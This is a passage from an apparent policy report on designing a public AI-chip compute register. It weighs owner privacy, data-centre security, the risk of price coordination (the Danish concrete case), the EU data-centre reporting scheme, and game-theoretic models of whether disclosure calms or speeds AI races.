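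A threshold would not help Amsel, whose holding is far above it. The register could instead publish the legal owner, the chip type and the count but replace her name with a code. For small farm payments, Scotland has similarly replaced the recipient's name with a unique reference number, according to the Scottish Government's *Common Agricultural Policy* guidance.

If all of Amsel's companies carried the same code, readers could still see that one person controlled them, without learning who she was. In the earlier example, her companies hold 15,000 H100s in each of four countries. Anyone could still add these up to 60,000, so researchers who measure concentration would lose almost nothing.

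If one of those companies were British, anyone could look up its controller on the Companies House website and so learn whose code appears in the other three countries. Giving each company a different code would prevent this, but readers could no longer tell that the same person controls them all. A chip register can therefore hide a person's name only as well as the company registers around it do, so a shared code would protect Amsel better in most EU countries than in Britain.

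People with a good reason could still apply to see the owner's name. The UK already publishes who controls companies but requires people to apply for information about trusts, according to a UK Government (2026) letter to a parliamentary committee. Guernsey plans to give British police direct access to its company register and to let journalists and campaigners apply for access, according to Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026). For a chip register, the EU's 12-working-day limit and the right to search by person would be worth copying, since the 2025 test showed that delays and narrow searches can easily make such access useless.

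Some owners might also need individual exemptions. The 2018 directive let countries hide an entry in exceptional cases, such as when publication would put the owner at disproportionate risk of kidnapping or blackmail, or when the owner was a child. The Court ruled that these exemptions were not enough to make it lawful to publish everyone else's details. They would be more useful in a register that withheld personal names by default, where they could also protect someone like WM from people who apply to see the names.

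## Could publication endanger data centres or weaken competition?

Publishing a compute register could endanger data centres and weaken competition, depending on which fields it contained and how often they were updated. The locations of many of the largest data centres are already public, so an attacker would learn more from seeing which building holds the most chips and who rents them. Exact, frequently updated figures could also help rivals avoid competing with one another, though the AI chip market differs in important ways from industries where this seems to have happened.

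### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The data centres were still offline in mid-September, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Amazon then announced that it could not restart several of the sites, as Geo News reported in *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Some customers lost their data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

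Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that they had also fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) presents this as Iran's claim, and in September Amazon attributed the damage to the drone strikes in March.

Amazon had publicly opened its data centres in Bahrain in 2019 and in the UAE in 2022, but like other large cloud companies, it does not usually publish street addresses. It is not publicly known how Iran chose its targets, so the attacks are not evidence that publicity puts data centres at risk. But they suggest that withholding an address offers little protection against a government with its own intelligence services.

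Governments sometimes publicise much more about a data centre than its address. In May 2025, Emirati leaders unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi during a visit by President Trump. Officials from both countries said that OpenAI would be the first tenant and would eventually take a fifth of the capacity. A public register would have added little to what officials had already announced about that complex.

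A public list would be more useful to attackers with fewer resources. In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty to planning to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Someone like him has no satellites or spies, so a searchable list would save him work, especially in finding smaller sites such as Brack Cloud's, which may not appear in any public database.

### The address and the facts behind it

Publishing a data centre's chip count could endanger it more than publishing its address, because the count can give an attacker a reason to choose it. Suppose ten similar data centres stand on the edge of one city, and local maps show them all. One holds 20,000 H100s, and the other nine store company records and run websites. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from a published list of the ten addresses, but could use published chip counts to identify the most valuable building.

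The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) made a similar argument about energy data, warning that figures for a site's electricity use and data traffic could give attackers "indications on where to focus attacks on strategically important locations". Its members also wanted to keep this data secret for commercial reasons, but the security argument does not depend on their motives.

The owner and tenant fields could add a political reason for an attack. The Wall Street Journal described Iran's targets as American data centres, and Amazon's ownership of its sites was obvious. Brack's building is less conspicuous. If Pellam AI were American and the register named it as the tenant, a hostile government could learn that the local company's building housed an American target. Naming a military tenant would be even more sensitive, which is one reason governments worry about sharing such data even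 with treaty partners.

Leaving out the address, as Jones's basic register does, helps only if readers cannot work it out. If Pellam had announced that it trained its models at Brack's only data centre, a reader could match the entry to the building in minutes. An owner with 30 sites would be much better protected, because the total in its entry could be spread among them in many ways.

Some governments keep a register's individual entries closed for this reason. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, describe the US Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a national database of organisations that handle dangerous germs and toxins. US law protects information about who holds which of these, and where, from disclosure, but the programme publishes yearly totals. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a register of AI models also be confidential. Germs are an imperfect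 comparison for chips, because a thief could use a stolen sample as a weapon, whereas a stolen chip is just valuable equipment.

Openness can also make attacks less damaging. Customers who know that most of a region's computing is in a few buildings have a reason to keep copies of their data elsewhere. Regional totals would be enough for this, without a published list of buildings.

### How published data can raise prices

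Competitors can keep prices high without agreeing to, as long as each expects the others to match any price cut. Secret discounts undermine this because a firm can win customers before its rivals respond, but published data can make those discounts visible.

Suppose Brack and one rival dominate the market for rented chips in Country B. Each earns $10 million a quarter if both keep prices high, and $4 million if they compete hard. A firm that secretly offers discounts earns $20 million a quarter until the other finds out, after which both compete hard. Over five years, the choice depends on how quickly the discounts come to light:

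| Time until the rival finds out | Extra profit before then | Profit lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $10 million | $114 million |
| One year | $40 million | $96 million |
| Two years | $80 million | $72 million |

Discounting pays only if the secret lasts almost two years. Anything that helps the firms detect it sooner also helps them keep prices high.

Danish officials may have accidentally weakened competition among concrete makers by publishing their prices. The firms had published list prices but gave builders confidential discounts that averaged more than a quarter. In October 1993 the competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around. It collected invoice prices for two grades of ready-mixed concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted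 Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%.

The change was clearest around Aarhus, where the study compared four plants owned by three firms. The authority released the first figures, for January 1994, on 8 April. Between April and July, prices at the four plants rose by 20–25%. Before publication, a firm's price could differ from the local average by as much as 30%. Afterwards the gap was 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

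Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete output grew by almost 20% in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. The industry also had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when it produced over 50% more than in 1994, its plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy costs barely changed, and cement became cheaper. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where many plants may already have faced little local competition.

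The study has important gaps, some of which Albaek and colleagues acknowledge. They had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority did not publish, so they could not directly compare prices with and without publication. The Aarhus region made up about 70% of the national price index, so the headline figure mostly reflects prices in one area. Overall concrete prices did not rise as much as prices for the two published grades. This supports the idea that publication caused the increase, but it is unclear how much more builders paid in total.

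Albaek and colleagues cite two studies that similarly found that US rail freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose their contract terms. The Danish authority stopped publishing concrete prices in December 1996.

### Would chip data have the same effect?

Cloud computing resembles the Danish concrete market in that a few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and cloud companies usually publish list prices but negotiate private discounts with large customers. A compute register would not record those discounts, but its tenant field could help expose them. If Pellam moved its 20,000 chips' worth of work from Brack to a rival, Brack would see the change in the register and might guess that the rival had offered a lower price. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that firms can detect secret price cuts by watching where customers go.

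Chip counts could also help firms keep prices high by building less, since each firm would want to know that the others were holding back too. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips is too rough for a rival to tell whether Google had added another 100,000. An exact register with quarterly updates would show this.

There are also good reasons to expect a different outcome for AI compute. The concrete market was stable, with few new firms and a product that changed little. AI companies are spending heavily to build more capacity than their rivals, and newer suppliers such as CoreWeave have grown quickly. Contracts can also be very large, and a supplier that used a secret discount to win a five-year lease on 20,000 chips would keep that income even after its rivals found out. Coordination therefore looks difficult while the market is growing fast, though it would become easier if growth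 slowed.

The Danish authority's original argument may also be stronger for chips than for concrete. Builders had little choice of supplier, because wet concrete hardens within about two hours and fewer than five plants could usually reach a given site. An AI developer can rent chips in another country, although moving large amounts of data takes time and money. A public list of suppliers could lead a start-up to a dozen smaller cloud companies it had never heard of. Those companies would gain too, since they cannot advertise as widely as Amazon or Microsoft.

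Customers and rivals want different information, however. A start-up looking for chips needs to know who rents out which types, and in which countries. The details most useful to rivals trying to avoid a price war are exactly how many chips a supplier added last month and which customer left, and the start-up needs neither.

### The EU's data-centre reporting scheme

The European Union has had to decide how much to publish about individual data centres. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report once a year on every site whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 400 H100s. The first reports were due in September 2024.

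Under the scheme, operators report the names of the owner and operator, the municipality, the floor area, the power demand of the equipment, and the site's energy and water use. They also report the capacity of their servers and storage, and how much data flows in and out. Because the scheme is about energy efficiency, they do not report how many AI chips they have. The database also has no field for tenants.

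Access to the database combines two of Jones's options with a central authority. Each government can read the entries for its own territory, and the European Commission can read all of them. Both must keep data about individual sites confidential. The public gets figures for each country and for the EU as a whole:

- the number of data centres that reported, and how many are in each size band;
- the total power demand, energy use and water use;
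- average efficiency scores, including separate averages for each type and size of data centre.

A country's average for one type or size appears only if at least three data centres contribute to it. The rule counts sites rather than owners, so if one company owned all three, the published average would be that company's average. The minimum does not apply to the totals, so if only one site in a country reported, the national figure for water use would be that site's figure. The p% rule that statistical offices use would catch both problems.

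The size bands reveal very little about large AI data centres. The top band covers everything above 10 megawatts, so it would include both a site like Brack's, at about 25 megawatts, and one like Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts.

### The dispute over site data

The EU directive behind the scheme requires data centres to publish information about their energy performance, except where the law protects trade secrets. The dispute is over how much that exception covers. Under the European Commission's first draft, in December 2023, the database would publish data in aggregated form. According to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE then each proposed adding the same article, which classified all information about individual sites as confidential. The final version, in March 2024, included it almost word for word.

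The new article made it much harder to get site data through freedom-of-information requests. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article could break EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The European Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency as long as confidential business information was protected.

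Sources close to the European Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the data was also kept secret because operators might stop reporting if it became public. Yet only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of their data reliable. A promise of secrecy is therefore not enough to make companies comply, and a compute register would need penalties or inspections as well. The low reporting rate does not prove that publication would have produced more reports, since operators may have found the forms difficult or ignored the deadline.

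In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to delete the article, as Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. The Commission had already drafted a narrower change in March. Its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would amend the secrecy rule just enough to allow a public efficiency label for each site. It would also end the collection of traffic data, which DIGITALEUROPE had listed among the figures it called a security risk. The Commission said that the label did not need the traffic data and that some operators had trouble reporting it.

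The label would grade each data centre from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which describes a revised draft from July. The grades would be based on the site's total energy use and its water use, each divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses. The European Commission put the rules forward on 21 September, and the European Parliament and national governments then had two months to examine them (The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026)). The first labels are due in 2027.

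A grade based on a ratio doesn't by itself reveal a site's size, because a 1-megawatt data centre and a 1,000-megawatt one can get the same grade. But readers can combine the grade with other public facts to estimate how much a site uses. If a permit showed that a site's equipment used 100 megawatts, an A for water would mean that the site used at most about 88 million litres a year at full power, and a G would mean more than 876 million. A compute register could similarly publish whether inspectors had confirmed an owner's declaration without publishing the number of chips.

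Data centres that support defence and civil protection would be exempt from reporting and labels. The exemption might draw attention to the sites it was meant to protect, because anyone could compare the list of labels with satellite images and notice a large building missing from the list.

### What residents want to know

People who live near a planned data centre usually know where it will be but often don't know who is behind it, because developers apply through companies with unfamiliar names. Meta, for example, used one called Laidley for its large data centre in Louisiana. Developers also ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so a councillor may know who the developer is but be unable to tell voters.

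Companies have some good reasons for hiding their role in a data centre project. A landowner who learned that the buyer was Meta would probably ask for more money, and a competitor might try to secure the same power supply first. Those reasons become much weaker once the company has bought the land and arranged the electricity, which is often when residents most want answers.

Secrecy can also continue long after a site opens. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from finding out how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up the following year, and the figures showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. The buildings' location and owner were already public, so releasing the figures mainly helped residents judge the effect on their water supply.

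In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers in several US states, including Florida and Wisconsin, proposed banning or limiting secrecy agreements between data-centre developers and local governments. Such laws could help residents more than a compute register would, because a planned building contains no chips. Tarn's chips would enter the register at the factory, but nothing would connect them to Canal Road until long after the council had approved the building. If planning applications had to name the developer's beneficial owner, residents would learn who it was in time to object.

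### Delay, coarse location and size bands

A government could publish old entries instead of current ones. The Danish case suggests that a short delay would do little to protect competition, since prices rose even though the figures were usually three months old. In the example of Brack and its rival, the delay would have to be about two years to make secret discounts worthwhile again. Researchers could still use two-year-old data to study who owns the market. But a neighbour would notice a false declaration two years late, by which time a smuggler could have moved the chips.

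Delay would do little to protect buildings, whose addresses rarely change, but it would help to protect tenants and chip counts.

A vaguer location works better for security, but only if the area contains several similar sites. The EU scheme records the municipality. In a small town with one data centre, publishing the municipality would identify the site. A safer rule would enlarge the area until it contained, say, at least five sites of similar size. An attacker who wanted Brack's 20,000 chips would then have five possible buildings to consider, though planning permits or news reports might rule some out. A vague location would not protect a site like Colossus 2, which is already on public maps.

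Size bands can reduce both harms. Suppose the top of each band were twice the bottom, such as 16,000 to 32,000 chips. Brack's 20,000 chips would fall in that band, and a rival could not tell if Brack added another 10,000. A neighbour could still spot a clerk's mistake that turned 20,000 into 2,000, because the entry would be in a much lower band. Officials would still have to look for 3,000 missing chips themselves, because nobody could find them using the public entries.

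Bands that double in size would also tell rivals little they could not already estimate about the largest owners. The top of Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips is about 1.5 times the bottom, which is narrower than a doubling band. The public knows almost nothing about small owners, so even a wide band would reveal something new about them. The bands would reveal most when an owner moved up from one to the next, because readers would know it had just passed a threshold such as 32,000 chips. Yearly updates would reveal the timing less precisely than quarterly ones.

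Tenants' identities are the hardest field to obscure. The register could replace Pellam's name with a category such as "AI developer", but a category such as "government" would point an attacker towards the most sensitive sites. It could give each tenant a code, but a supplier that had just lost a customer would recognise that customer from the date and the number of chips. A count of tenants for each country would avoid both problems but would not show who was renting from whom.

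## Does knowing a rival's compute calm an AI race or speed it up?

Knowing a rival's compute can calm an AI race or speed it up, depending largely on how close the rivals are. A government that fears its rival has two million AI chips may relax if it learns the true figure is half a million. But a government that learns its rival is only slightly behind may cut safety tests to stay ahead.

Treaty-party access would inform rival governments, and full public release would also inform rival companies, which might learn something different. The United States has far more AI compute than China, so American and Chinese officials would mostly see how large that gap is. The leading AI developers are closer to each other in compute, and a public register that named tenants would show whether, for example, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was shrinking.

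### A race in which the least careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

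The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that builds a working AI;
- 1 − e for a team whose rival builds one, where e is the "enmity" between them;
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. For each condition, they find the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own level.

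When e is 1 and µ is 2, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, whoever its rival is. Weak teams take big risks, but they win only when the other team is even weaker.

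If both teams' capabilities are known, a close rival forces the leader to take risks. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.4. The rival would accept the resulting disaster risk of just over 60% because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.1, where the rival cannot beat it even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

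| Capabilities | Disaster risk if each team knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.7 | 25% | 20% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Openness slightly reduces the risk when the gap between teams is wide, but greatly increases it when the gap is narrow. The difference in risk between openness and secrecy grows when capability matters more than corner-cutting. When µ, the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, is 4, the average risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if each also knows the other's. Under secrecy, a race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while an open race is dangerous whenever the teams are close.

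Even in this model, secrecy is sometimes riskier than sharing. If e and µ are both 0.5, the average risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and capability counts for little. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

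### When luck decides the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. If k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are the two states' scores, the chance that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)))

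The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50.

In this model, openness is much less dangerous when luck matters a lot, because cutting corners then adds too little to a state's chance of winning to be worth the danger, even against an equal. If two equally capable states know each other's strength and e is 1, the disaster risk is 1 − 2/m, provided m is at least 2. The risk is zero when m is 2, 50% when m is 4 and 90% when m is 20.

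Secrecy loses its advantage in such a race, because a state that knows it is weak still takes risks with safety, not knowing whether its rival is too strong for those risks to help. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches 6 and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists could forecast fairly accurately how long building one would take, and US spending rose sharply.

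On this view, governments should be open early and more careful later, but it is hard to say how far AI has come. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited a survey of experts who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every job by 2060. If progress is now faster and more predictable than those experts expected, m has probably risen, which weakens the case for openness between close rivals.

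### The missile gap

Secrecy helped drive the missile race of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union hoped to discourage the United States from competing, but the boast had the opposite effect. Late that year, US Air Force intelligence expected 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In early 1960 the CIA expected 36 by the end of the year, but the Soviet Union deployed two.

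Satellite photographs settled the matter. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful CORONA spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, and a mission in late 1961 provided definitive proof. By then, the United States had about 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

This is good evidence that a false estimate can speed up a race, but weaker evidence that correcting the estimate will slow one down. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it learned the estimate was wrong.

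The missile gap also shows why a register would need inspectors to check that declared chips exist, as well as to look for hidden ones. A government that wanted to deter its rivals could exaggerate its holdings, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. If the rivals believed it, they might buy more chips instead of giving up.

Accurate news can start a race too. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the United States was behind in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but they do not test it on a larger set of races, and other causes might explain the differences between the cases.

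### Chips are an imperfect sign of capability

In both race models, openness reveals a rival's capability, but a register would reveal only its chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models capability and compute separately. A developer uses its chips to serve customers, build stronger models and do safety research, and a register would not show how it divides them. Suppose Country A has 1 million H100-equivalents and uses half of them to build stronger models, while Country B has 600,000 and uses 90%. B would look much weaker in the register, even though it uses 540,000 for this work and A uses 500,000.

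More chips also bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a country with four times as much research compute progresses only twice as fast. A country can progress by learning from its rival's methods, too. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress this way and 19% from its own research.

Compute still affects how quickly a rival could catch up. If the leader paused, that follower would need 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that a chip count is a better guide to a rival's future speed than to its present position.

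*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that rival powers share the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. The updates would provide information that a chip count lacks and help governments decide when to restrain development together. However, Armstrong and colleagues consider the information in such updates the most dangerous kind for close rivals.

### What else the race models leave out

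The race models fix each side's capability in advance, so a team can respond to news only by changing how careful it is. A real government or company could order more chips after learning a rival's chip count, or cancel orders if the count was lower than it had feared. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat budgets as fixed.

Governments know their own compute holdings and can already estimate the computing power of rivals' largest sites, so disclosure would mostly replace rough estimates with exact counts. Rough estimates can themselves speed up a race. If a rival's compute could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a cautious planner may prepare for 2.5 million. An exact count of 1.2 million would remove that reason to hurry.

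A wide gap may not be calming either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, when rivals are moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, which suggests that a wide gap is calming. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap increased the danger when rivals were very hostile.

### Newer models of disclosure

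No known published model tests how rivals would respond to a compute register, but several from 2025 and 2026 come close. In Gan's, the closest, two countries agree to declare their compute, let inspectors count their chips, and stop building stronger AI models, but either could still cheat. Compute keeps growing in the meantime, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could overtake the best existing models, and the less time the other country would have to respond.

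In Gan's example, the pause can last 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. A trusted register would presumably lower the cost, since inspectors would know where to look. But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger that it will expose a state's weaknesses, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's model.

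*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that could both limit their progress to the pace of safety research. Each sees the other's progress only after a delay. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the delay is a year, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the danger of disaster is moderate, the firms hold back only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is low, they race however short the delay is.

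A register would only partly shorten this delay. It would soon show that a rival had bought 100,000 chips, but not that the rival had moved 100,000 existing chips from serving customers to training a new model.

Faster news can also undermine restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm decides when to stop for good but fears that its rival never will. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may wait and neither stops. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, the firms can still stop together when news takes on average less than about seven months or more than about 28 months, but they always race when the delay is in between. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore do harm even if a large one would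 help.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory whose public warning about a dangerous capability also hints at its progress. The hint can spur a rival that thinks it can catch up, but it discourages one that thinks it can't. Laboratories with the most to lose often stay silent, which limits how often rivals respond. A compulsory register would remove this limit because chip owners could not legally stay silent. Ding also finds that each public warning is less likely to make a rival speed up if laboratories can report confidentially as well. This gives some support to showing sensitive entries to a small group before showing them to everyone.

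### A register that comes with limits

The race models let teams abandon their precautions, but a treaty could prevent this. In the race between teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, the risk of disaster is 90% when each team knows both capabilities. If inspectors enforced a minimum safety level of 0.8, that risk would fall to at most 20%. The teams would still know how close they were, but neither could gain by cutting safety below the minimum. The register could help inspectors find the chips, though they would also need to see what the chips were doing.

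*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The compute register would help the leader check that its rival was not assembling the chips for a forbidden project. The rival could also use it to see how far behind it was, and so how much it would give up by staying out of the race.
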